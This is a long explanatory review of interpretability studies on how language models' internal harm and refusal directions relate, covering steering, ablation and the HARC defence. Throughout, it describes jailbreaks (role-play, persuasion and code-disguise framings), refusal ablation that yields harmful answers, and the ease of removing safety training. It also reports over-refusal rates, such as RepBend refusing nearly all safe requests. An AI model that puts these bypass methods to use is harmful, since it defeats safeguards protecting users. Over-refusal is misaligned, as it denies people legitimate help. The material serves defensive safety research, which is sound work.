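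Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the second column. The activations at the template marker might still represent harm, but incorrectly. If the model treats a harmful request as harmless by that point, the request's activations will group with those of harmless requests, and the model will accept it. Grouping alone can't distinguish a wrong judgement about harm from a separate decision to comply.

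In Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only around 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, an angle of about 84 degrees. The harm directions varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did. The overall harm direction is therefore an average over several directions, and its angle to the refusal direction could depend on which harms the researchers included.

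Zhao and colleagues used the harm readings to build a detector that classifies a request by whether its activation at the last token is closer to the harmful or the harmless average. On persuasive jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, the detector was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. Training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on the harm readings. Information about harm was often available when refusal failed, as one would expect if some failures happen after detection.

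### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Arditi's group found that steering harmless requests along the refusal direction makes a model refuse them. Zhao and colleagues got the same result with the harm direction in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Harm detection and refusal are therefore related, and the result fits a sequence in which the model detects harm and then refuses, much as a person in a stop-signal task hears a tone and then cancels a key press.

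A sceptic could say that the supposed harm direction is just a second refusal direction. To test this, Zhao's group needed a situation in which judging a request harmful and producing refusal words would lead to different answers. They described a user's request and asked the model whether it could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Zhao and colleagues give the results for a cake and a bomb as examples:

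| Request | Answer without steering | After steering along harm | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

The harm column is good evidence that the harm direction does more than make refusal words more likely. When the user asks for a cake recipe, adding the direction pushes the model towards a refusal, but in the question task it pushes the model towards "Certainly", a word more typical of compliance. The simplest explanation is that the direction changes how harmful the model judges the request to be, and that the model uses this judgement in both tasks.

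The refusal column is harder to interpret. Zhao's group concludes from the cake example that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement mostly unchanged. But "No" is the kind of word this direction promotes, so the model might have answered "No" even if its judgement had changed. In the bomb example, the steered model's "No" would literally mean that making a bomb could not cause harm. The direction much more likely promoted the word "No", in which case the answer no longer reveals the model's judgement.

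A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary commented that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words the model has learned to use for refusing. Zhao added that when the steered model isn't told to choose between two words, it sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes still answers with something like "No".

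Repeating the experiment with the answer words swapped would help show whether a direction changes the model's judgement of harm or only makes a particular word more likely. The model would have to say "No" if the request could cause harm and "Certainly" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction to the cake request should then produce "No", because "No" would now mean that the request could cause harm. A refusal direction that merely promotes the word "No" would produce "No" for the cake request in both versions.

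### Cosines across the layers and during the answer

The cosine between the harm and refusal directions can vary a lot across a model's layers, which a single value for the whole model hides. In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests at every layer of two open models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and fell in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network and rose sharply at layer 28. The choice of layer could therefore determine whether harm and refusal appear closely related in Llama.

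Chua's group also looked for harm and refusal while the model was writing. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: benign answers, refusals, and harmful answers that they obtained by ablating the refusal direction. From these they calculated two more directions:

harm during the answer = (average for harmful answers) − (average for benign answers)

refusal during the answer = (average for refusals) − (average for harmful answers)

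The refusals and the harmful answers responded to the same requests, so subtracting one from the other removes much of what is specific to the request. In Llama, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 (about 74 degrees) at layer 27. In Qwen, it rose from 0.42 to 0.69 (about 46 degrees) between the same layers.

The construction affects these figures because the average for harmful answers appears in both formulas, with opposite signs. If the three averages were equally far apart, the construction alone would give a cosine of −0.5. The positive values mean that the step from harmful answers to refusals points partly in the same direction as the step from benign answers to harmful ones. A different choice of contrasts would give different angles for the same three averages.

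The harm and refusal readings in successful jailbreaks varied with the type of attack. With one type, the harm reading at the end of the request stayed high while the refusal reading fell. With another, the harm reading fell below zero while the refusal reading rose, but the model still complied. A third type left both readings low. Once the model had begun a harmful answer, both readings were high for the first two types and moderate for the third. Chua and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal during the answer comes too late to change the model's course.

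The second attack is a problem for any account that equates the refusal reading with refusal execution, because the reading was high but the model did not refuse. Even when researchers can cause refusals by adding a direction, the reading along that direction may not show on every request whether the model is about to refuse.

These patterns also come from particular trained copies of each model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training and compared which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts each one failed to refuse. Failures correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run (the long first stage of training on general text), but at only 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data from different random seeds. An attack that suppresses refusal but not harm in one copy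 of Llama might therefore work differently in a copy trained from scratch on the same data. However, some of the geometry in *HARC* recurred in five model families, including the separation of harm and refusal during the answer, though the separation before the answer varied more between families.

### Training the two directions to rise together

Chua's group treats the gap between harm and refusal as a weakness to repair. Their method, HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. On a harmful request, it adds a penalty

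L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harm direction, p_ref is the corresponding cosine for refusal at the template marker, and *m* is a target. On a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both readings down to zero. The method applies penalties of the same form during the answer.

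Suppose the target is 0.5 and a harmful request has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1. The harm term is zero because the harm reading is above the target, and the refusal term is 0.4. Training therefore strengthens refusal on this request but not harm detection. Because each term depends only on its own reading, a model could satisfy the formula with two separate mechanisms, as long as both respond to harmful requests.

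Chua and colleagues measured how often four types of jailbreak succeeded and how often the models refused questions from XSTest, which sound dangerous but are safe. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples and with RepBend, an earlier method that alters a model's activations more broadly.

| Training | Llama: successful attacks | Llama: safe requests refused | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: safe requests refused |
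|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

RepBend resists more attacks mainly because it makes the models refuse nearly everything. HARC reduced both types of error on these tests, though Llama's rate on a second over-refusal test rose from 7.4% to 8.1%. Average scores on general ability barely changed.

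The benefit may not come entirely from the coupling penalty. HARC also trains the model on written refusals and penalises it for changing its answers to harmless requests. The ordinary fine-tuning in the table used the refusals but neither penalty, so the penalty for changing harmless answers could account for some of the difference in over-refusal.

HARC was least effective against an attack that disguises requests as code, which still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues argue that this is because the penalty can only amplify an existing reading, and these requests barely register on either direction. The formula doesn't support that explanation, because a cosine is most sensitive to small changes in the activation when the angle is 90 degrees. The training data may have contained too few requests of this kind. HARC is also easy to remove for anyone who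 can retrain the model, since about 160 harmful examples were enough.

Chua's group recomputed the harm and refusal directions after training and found that their cosine similarity had risen in the trained layers and in later layers. Training can therefore change the angle between the two directions. HARC's success also suggests that the original models often detected harm without refusing, but a weak link between detection and refusal would explain this just as well as complete independence.

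### What a right angle shows

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. In *n* dimensions, their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A typical vector in a model with seven or eight billion parameters has 4,096 numbers, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Zhao's cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But the overlap is still small, since only 1% of one direction's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the other.

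Researchers disagree on how small the cosine between two directions must be to call them orthogonal (at right angles). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls a cosine of 0.16 between harm and refusal "near-orthogonal" in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. Its subtitle also calls the routing "harm-keyed", so researchers can evidently find a wide angle and still think that refusal depends on harm. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) is stricter. It finds a cosine of 0.252 between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself, and calls them distinct but not orthogonal, noting that some work uses 0.1 as the threshold. But Chua's group describes pairs of harm and refusal directions in Llama's late layers as near-orthogonal, although one pair has a cosine of 0.27.

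The cosine also depends on the coordinates. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying every activation's second number by 3 turns them into (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose cosine is −0.8. The next layer could divide the second number by 3 again, leaving the model's answers unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) discusses one principled choice of coordinates, called whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Cosines before and after whitening can be quite different, and neither set describes the model's behaviour by itself.

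Even an exact right angle doesn't mean that the two readings are unrelated. Let *u* and *v* be perpendicular directions of length one, and suppose that every activation has the form

h = s(u + v),

where *s* varies from request to request. The reading along *u* is h·u = s, because v·u is zero, and the reading along *v* is also *s*. If *u* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0, 1), the activations might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The directions are at right angles, and yet anyone who knows one reading knows the other exactly.

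Two directions can also be close together while the readings along them vary independently. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. If every activation has the form (3a, −4a + 5b), where *a* and *b* vary independently, the reading along the first direction is 3a and the reading along the second is 2.4a − 2.4a + 3b, or 3b.

In general, the correlation between readings along *u* and *v* is

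uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activations varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together. The angle between *u* and *v* leaves Σ out. A right angle guarantees zero correlation only when the activations vary equally in every direction, and real activations don't.

The models in *HARC* are close to the first example when the requests are straightforward. Plain harmful requests raised both readings and benign requests raised neither, so the readings must correlate across a mixture of the two kinds of request, even at layers where the directions are nearly perpendicular. Zhao and colleagues found that the readings sometimes diverge, but they had deliberately included mistakes and jailbreaks. The correlation therefore depends on the choice of requests as well as on the model.

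The race model assumes that go and stop times on the same trial are stochastically independent. The angle between the harm and refusal directions can't show that harm and refusal are independent in this sense, because each direction is an average and the angle doesn't measure how the readings vary from one request to the next.

### Recognising an impossible problem

Du and Hu (2026) found an unusually broad set of near-right angles while studying a reason for not answering other than harm. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, they gave language models maths and coding problems that have no valid answer, such as cot(−540°), which is undefined. Models often answer these anyway, in this case with 0. Du and Hu wanted to know whether the models failed to recognise that the problem was impossible, or recognised this but answered anyway.

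The experiments covered 11 models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. In each model, a direction separated impossible problems from similar possible ones before the model began to answer. The average AUC was about 0.94, meaning that the impossible problem scored higher along this direction than the possible one in about 94% of random pairs. Steering along the direction also changed whether models treated a problem as valid. On the clearest maths and coding tests, the share of answers it changed was 33 to 52 percentage points higher than with a random direction.

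Du and Hu compared this direction with the one for refusing harmful requests. The cosine similarity averaged 0.087 and never exceeded 0.130. They reasoned that it should be close to 1 if recognising an impossible problem used the same pathway as safety refusal. They concluded that the models recognise the impossibility, but that the safety-refusal pathway is not set up to use that signal.

The reasoning about the cosine is doubtful. In Llama 2, the harm direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of only about 0.1, yet adding it makes the model refuse. The studies used different models and methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a cosine near 0.1 is compatible with a strong influence on refusal as well as with little or none. Du and Hu's conclusion is plausible for a simpler reason. They checked up to 50 impossible problems per test and found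 essentially no answers that were pure refusals.

Du and Hu's figures also depend on their choice of coordinates. Before comparing the directions, they removed the 100 main ways in which activations varied among solvable problems, such as by topic and format. When they left that variation in, the average cosine rose from 0.087 to 0.240, and one cosine reached 0.781. Removing the variation is reasonable for isolating impossibility, but the higher figures might be better for measuring how much the two directions overlap in the model's ordinary activations.

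The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for impossibility but carried some information about it. On the maths problems, readings along the refusal direction separated possible from impossible ones with an average AUC of 0.834 (0.5 is chance). Du and Hu attribute this to the shared variation in topic and format. The s(u + v) example is an idealized version of the same effect.

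They also checked whether the wide angle results from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In six pairs of models from before and after that training, the cosine was already low beforehand and changed by only 0.037 on average. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in 12 small models, including some without assistant training and some that had lost the ability to refuse. Models can therefore represent harm without a working refusal mechanism, but these findings don't show whether a refusal mechanism can work without a representation of harm.

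### Removing one direction and measuring the other

Researchers can test more directly whether two directions are independent by changing one and measuring the effect on the other. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did this with several refusal directions in the same model. They searched for directions that produce refusals when added and prevent them when ablated, while leaving other answers unchanged, using optimisation rather than subtracting averages. They found families of such directions, spanning up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

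To test whether perpendicular directions are independent, researchers searched for a refusal direction at an exact right angle to the difference-of-means one. Geometrically, removing one of two perpendicular directions can't change the reading along the other at the same place in the network. But when they ablated either direction throughout the model on 128 harmful requests, the other became weaker in the later layers.

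Refusal can depend on harm even when their directions are at right angles, because later layers compute new activations from what earlier layers pass on. Consider a toy model whose activations have two numbers, a harm reading and a refusal reading. After the first layer, a harmful request has the activation (5, 0). The second layer adds 0.8 times the harm reading to the refusal reading, which gives (5, 4). Removing the harm reading after the first layer gives (0, 0), so the second layer adds nothing and no refusal signal appears. Removing the refusal reading instead leaves the harm reading at 5. Refusal therefore depends entirely on harm in this model, but not the reverse. Adding (5, 0) to a harmless request's activation after the first layer would also produce a refusal signal of 4, similar to what Zhao's group found when they added the harm direction to real models.

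Wollschläger and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer in question,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ),

where *x* is the model's activation and the ablation applies at every layer. In words, removing either direction must not change how strongly the other one appears. The toy model fails because removing harm changes refusal, even though removing refusal leaves harm as it was. The condition has a small quirk, since ablation shortens the activation and so can raise its cosine with the other direction when nothing else has changed. With thousands of dimensions, the effect is usually slight.

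When Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this condition to their search, they found several refusal directions that barely affected one another. Ablating any one of them made models comply with harmful requests more often than ablating a random direction did, though each new direction had less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, ablating several together increased compliance more than ablating one, and ablating four or more increased it more than ablating the difference-of-means direction. This is reasonable evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that they optimised all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

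Mechanisms that are representationally independent can still be statistically dependent. Suppose a model has two refusal mechanisms that both respond to harm but never affect each other. Removing one would leave the other unchanged, so they would be representationally independent. But their readings would rise and fall together from request to request, because both depend on how harmful the request is. If they were the runners in a race model, their finishing times would probably be correlated too.

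Wollschläger's group tested only refusal directions in this way, so their results can't show how harm relates to refusal. Zhao's steering experiments suggest that harm and refusal would fail the condition, since adding the harm direction produces refusals, but adding a direction is a different intervention from removing it. Wu and colleagues claim "structural independence" between recognising harm and refusing, and testing that claim requires interventions on both.

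## Whether refusal depends on harm detection

The "structural independence" that Wu and colleagues claim for recognising harm and refusing could mean several things. The meaning that matters most to engineers is causal independence: changing one process leaves the other as it was. If refusal is causally independent of harm detection, then

P(refuse | harm reading set to a) = P(refuse | harm reading set to b), for all levels a and b.

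"Set" means that a researcher forces the reading to that level while the model runs. Observing the readings isn't enough to show that refusal depends on them. If a certain word in a request raised the harm reading and also triggered a refusal by a separate route, the reading and refusal would be correlated across requests, but forcing the reading to zero would not prevent any refusals.

Causal influence can also go in only one direction. In the toy model from the previous section, removing the harm reading eliminated the refusal signal, but removing the refusal signal left the harm reading at 5. To show that harm and refusal are causally independent, researchers would have to change each one and find no effect on the other.

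### Adding harm to ambiguous prompts

Wu and colleagues studied the open chat models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They based their claim partly on the cosine between their harm and refusal directions, which was about −0.9 in the early layers and approached the range for random pairs of vectors in the late layers. They also intervened on the models, which is a better test.

For one of these interventions, they wrote 100 prompts that each had a harmless and a harmful reading. Half asked for a story and half for instructions. They added the harm direction while the model answered, then counted how many answers took the harmful reading and recorded what the model did in those cases.

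| Model | Answers that took the harmful reading | Of these, refusals | Of these, harmful content with a warning | Of these, harmful content without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0% |

Without steering, none of the answers that took a harmful reading was a refusal. With steering, Mistral refused 69 of the 100 prompts on the basis of a harmful reading, and Qwen refused 90. Changing the harm reading clearly changed refusal in these two models, so refusal was not causally independent of harm detection. Wu's group acknowledges this and calls the pattern "defensive coupling".

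Llama is the only one of the three models that fits the claim, with four refusals among 42 harmful readings. The other 38 answers came with warnings, so the added harm signal did make the model more cautious. The low refusal rate may also partly reflect what the prompts asked for. In Wu and colleagues' examples from Llama, the steered model made stories darker but declined requests for instructions, and a chat model has little reason to refuse to write a grim story. Wu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that refusal stayed dormant because the prompts did not break any rule.

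They also disabled the attention heads they had identified as critical for refusal, then amplified the harm direction by factors of up to 20. The refusal rate stayed at 0%, but this test could not have detected an effect of the harm direction on refusal that runs through those heads.

Another experiment added the refusal direction to harmless requests from two datasets. Llama then refused 96% and 64% of them, up from none. The effect was weaker in Mistral (42% and 6%) and Qwen (18% and 28%). A model can therefore refuse a request that contains no harm. But this doesn't show that refusal is normally independent of harm detection, because adding the direction could bypass a step that refusal usually depends on. The experiment also didn't measure harm detection, so it can't show whether refusing affects it.

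### A shared term in the two directions

The geometry also has a problem, although this is an inference from the formulas in *Knowing without Acting*, which does not report it.

Let C be the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones in the intact model. Let M be the same difference with the refusal heads disabled. Wu and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests with the heads disabled, so their harm direction points in approximately the same direction as M.

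For the refusal direction, they measured how much the heads changed the activation for each request, then trained a probe to separate the changes for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. That direction approximately follows

(harmful, intact − harmful, disabled) − (harmless, intact − harmless, disabled) = C − M.

M therefore appears in both directions, with opposite signs. The cosine between them is

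cos(M, C − M) = (M·C − |M|²) / (|M| × |C − M|),

and the −|M|² in the numerator pushes it below zero. Suppose M is (1, 0) and C is (0, 1), so they have equal length and are at right angles. C − M is then (−1, 1), and its cosine with M is −0.71. Whenever C and M have equal length and differ at all, the cosine is negative. If the cosine between C and M is 0.5, for example, the cosine between M and C − M is −0.5.

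The value can be strongly negative even when the heads do very little. If M is (10, 0) and C is (8, 1), the two contrasts point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99. But C − M is (−2, 1), and its cosine with M is −0.89. Heads that only reduced the contrast between harmful and harmless requests by a fifth would therefore produce values like those near −0.9 in the early layers, which Wu's group interprets as a reflex in which recognising harm suppresses the model's output.

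The late layers are ambiguous for a different reason. The cosine is zero when the heads leave the contrast along M unchanged and add a component at a right angle to it, as when M is (10, 0) and C is (10, 3). Heads that read the harm signal and write a refusal signal in a new direction would do this. The late-layer geometry is therefore what one would expect whether refusal was independent of harm or depended on it completely.

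The shared term can't explain everything, because probes only roughly match differences of averages, and a constant bias would not make the cosine rise from −0.9 to about zero across the layers. So the heads' effect on the activations must change with depth. But the negative values in the early layers are poor evidence that harm and refusal start out as opposites.

Chua and colleagues, whose two formulas have no term in common, found a different profile in Llama 3.1 8B, where the cosine peaked around layer 12 and then fell. The directions end up far apart in both studies. The studies also differ in their tokens, data and methods, so comparing them can't show that the shared term caused the different profiles. The comparison does show that the change from opposition to independence, which Wu's group calls universal, depends on how researchers construct the directions.

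Other choices give nearly parallel directions. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary conversation with settings where a request reaches the model through a tool. Where researchers could estimate both directions, the cosine between the harm and refusal directions was 0.76 to 0.97 of its ceiling. They could not reliably estimate a refusal direction for most of the models, because the models refused so many of the requests in conversation.

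### Steering Sarvam-30B at every step

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, August 2026) combines a broad analysis with a causal test on Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers send each token through six of 128 specialised subnetworks. Like many multilingual models, it sometimes complies with a request in an Indian language that it would refuse in English.

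They used 100 harmful requests, each with a matching harmless version, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They computed the harm direction from harmful and harmless requests, read at the input, and the refusal direction from refused and accepted requests, read where the model outputs its verdict. Neither direction's formula includes the other direction, which avoids the problem with C and M. With the languages pooled, the cosine between the two directions never exceeded 0.10 at any layer, though it reached 0.15 for Tamil alone.

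Adding the harm direction produced refusals, so a wide angle between directions does not mean they are causally independent. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests that the model had accepted in the Indian languages and added the harm direction at layer 10 each time the model produced a token. The model then refused 65% of them, with a confidence interval of 50% to 78%, compared with about 13% when they added a random direction of the same size. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests, so it did not make the model refuse everything.

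The effect depended on the layer. In a separate sweep at the same strength, steering restored refusal in 87% of cases at layer 5, 93% at layer 8 and 80% at layer 10, but in only 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The difference between 80% and 65% at layer 10 suggests that these percentages are imprecise, but the drop after layer 10 is large enough to be informative. Kompella and Mahajan take it as a sign that layers 11 and 12 are roughly where the model's refusal is determined.

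Adding the harm direction at layer 10 during one pass through the model had no such effect. They estimated how likely a refusal word was at each later layer by treating that layer's activation as if it were the model's final one. The table shows the change in the natural logarithm of that probability.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of a refusal word | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

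At layer 10, steering made the refusal word about five and a half times as likely, but at the output the word was only about a quarter as likely as without steering. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the refusal forms as the model writes, and that no single pass converts detected harm into a refusal.

This conclusion is plausible for a model that reasons first. A stronger harm signal could lead it to write that the request is harmful, and it would then read those words before answering. The harm signal would still cause the refusal, though partly through the text. The single-pass test is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Without steering, the log-probability of a refusal word at the output was about −38, a probability of roughly 2 in 100 quadrillion, perhaps because the model would normally have started reasoning first. From such a low starting point, a small amount of steering was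 unlikely to show an effect.

Kompella and Mahajan also say that Sarvam-30B's weaker safety in Indian languages is not a failure to detect harm, because the harm direction for English is nearly the same as those for the Indian languages, with a cosine of 0.90 at layer 11. But the contrast between harmful and harmless requests was much larger in English, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. If adding more of the harm direction restores refusal, the original signal may have been too weak. The steering result therefore supports a causal link from the harm direction to refusal, but it is also some evidence against the claim that detection works equally well in every language.

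Refusal also seems to depend on what happens after detection. At the last layer, one component pushed towards refusal and the attention block pushed against it with almost equal force. Halving the attention block's output restored refusal for 54% of the harmful requests the model had accepted and made it refuse only one of 35 harmless ones. A model can therefore detect harm and still answer because a later component suppresses the refusal.

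The evidence about steering at every step comes only from Sarvam-30B. The second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, does not write out its reasoning, and Kompella and Mahajan used it to check only their account of the late layers. Another language model judged most of the answers, and nobody measured how much the steering damaged the model's fluency. Adding the refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five attempts, so in this model the direction may reflect refusal more than cause it.

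### Other influences at wide angles

In Llama 3.1 8B, as in Sarvam-30B, one direction can influence the behaviour associated with another even when the angle between them is wide. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona whose cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18. Adding it at layer 20 reduced the refusal rate on 313 forbidden requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, although only 42% of the answers complied and 56% were incoherent.

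Zhong and Li then removed the persona direction, which restored refusal to 96.8% at layer 20 and 85.9% at layer 22. They had added the direction at layer 20, so removing it there mostly cancels the steering before it can have any effect, and the layer 22 result is more informative. Removing a random direction at layer 22 left refusal at 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction barely helped at layer 14 (2.6% refusals) but raised refusal to 65.5% at layers 22 and 24 together. In this model, then, refusal depends on something other than harm, and that influence can overcome a refusal signal from an earlier layer.

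The same caution applies to directions for refusal itself, which can differ widely and still act through largely the same connections in a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) derived refusal directions by three methods in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between them were 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of 65 to 84 degrees). For each direction, they searched for the smallest set of connections that reproduced at least 85% of its steering effect, which took roughly a tenth of the connections. The sets overlapped by about 90% or more, and a set found with one direction also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

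### Swapping the harm signal

Adding a harm signal shows that harm can cause refusal, but researchers have to remove or replace the signal to show that a model relies on harm when it refuses an ordinary request.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (September 2026) ran OLMo-3 7B, an open model, on 42 matched pairs of requests and copied part of the activations from one request in each pair to the other. The copied part was at first a single harm direction and was then expanded to a three-dimensional space that represents moral content more broadly. If refusal used this broader content, copying more of it should have changed refusal more.

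Copying more than the harm direction had little further effect on refusal, but the model's judgements about whether an action was right or wrong kept changing as the copied part grew. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses the harm signal but not the wider moral content behind those judgements. However, about three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral space.

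Three other models gave mixed results. Refusal in GPT-OSS also used the harm signal, but the model's written reasoning could cause or prevent a refusal. Refusal in Llama 3.1 8B used broader moral content. Qwen 2.5 7B seemed to use more than harm, though the sample was too small to be sure. Reblitz-Richardson treats this comparison as a consistency check and the OLMo-3 experiment as the main causal test, so the most specific evidence comes from one model and 42 pairs.

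The same work also has evidence about the reverse influence, that of refusal on moral judgement. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 reduced refusals from 25% of the test requests to none, but changed the moral judgement score by only 0.02. A probe could still identify moral content with 100% accuracy. Moral judgement is broader than harm detection, so these results don't measure harm detection directly. They do agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its harm readings.

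Together these experiments suggest that refusal depends on harm detection, with little dependence in the other direction. Changing harm detection changes refusal in most of the models tested, though only weakly in Llama on Wu's prompts, and disabling refusal leaves harm detection mostly intact. This is what one would expect if detection and refusal were two steps in a sequence. It also explains how a model can detect harm and still comply even though the two steps are linked, because refusal can fail after detection has succeeded.

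Reblitz-Richardson's measurements also help explain why researchers so often find wide angles. At the last template marker, where researchers usually read the refusal direction, activations have only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three models with a reported figure. In OLMo-3, the standard measurement could not detect moral content at the marker. Harm and refusal are therefore easiest to read at different tokens, so if one influences the other, attention has to carry that influence between tokens.

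### From the request to the start of the answer

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for a link of this kind. They called the proposed link between the distinction a model makes at the request and its decision to refuse the "safety relay". Their jailbreaks surround a harmful request with a role-play framing without hiding it. They wrote four framings and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, using requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Depending on the model and collection, the models refused 41% to 99.4% of plain harmful requests but at most 10.4% of framed ones, averaged over the four framings.

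Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same form. At a given layer and place in the text, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They did this once without the framing, which gave the plain contrast, and once with it, which gave the framed contrast. They then calculated

score = (framed contrast · plain contrast) / |plain contrast|².

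A score of 1 means the distinction between harmful and harmless is as strong as it is without the framing, and a score of 0 means it has disappeared along its original direction. If the plain contrast is (4, 0), a framed contrast of (3, 2) scores 12/16, or 0.75, and one of (0.4, 1) scores 0.1.

They called the score *harmfulness retention* when they calculated it over the words of the request and *refusal transfer* when they used the markers that open the assistant's turn. The second name is slightly misleading because both scores compare harmful with harmless requests. Neither score measures refusal directly or tracks anything moving from the request to the markers.

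The next analysis compared requests where the framing had removed a refusal with requests where the model still refused. The table gives the AdvBench results, averaged over the last quarter of the layers.

| Model | Retention, refusal lost | Retention, refusal kept | Transfer, refusal lost | Transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
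| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | no cases | 0.07 | no cases |

Retention was high whether or not the model refused, so it hardly predicts refusal. Transfer was two to three times as high when the model refused. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, where transfer scores in the first three models were 0.17 to 0.25 for lost refusals and 0.35 to 0.40 for kept ones. Some groups were tiny, and one had only a single kept refusal, but the difference remained when Chowdhury and colleagues excluded the smallest groups and measured both groups against the same plain contrast.

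Language models process text from left to right, which explains part of the gap between retention and transfer. Text after the request can change the activations at the start of the answer but not those at the request. Some of the harm signal at the request would therefore survive any framing that places instructions after it. This doesn't explain why transfer was lower for lost refusals than for kept ones, which is the more informative comparison.

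To test for a causal effect, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to repair the signal. For framed requests that the model had stopped refusing, they added the plain contrast minus the framed contrast to one layer's activations at the start of the answer. With the best settings on AdvBench, Llama refused 100% of these requests under all four framings, Gemma refused 92.3% to 100%, and Qwen 2.5 refused 71.1% to 100%. For Qwen3, repair raised refusal by 99.2 and 100 percentage points under two framings but by only 0.2 under a third.

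They also removed the plain contrast from requests without framing. Llama then failed to refuse at least 95% of the harmful requests it had refused before, and Qwen 2.5 at least 92%. In Gemma the figure was 65% to 76%, and in Qwen3 refusal fell by only 6.4 percentage points. All these numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same requests to calculate the directions, choose the best layer and strength, and measure the effect.

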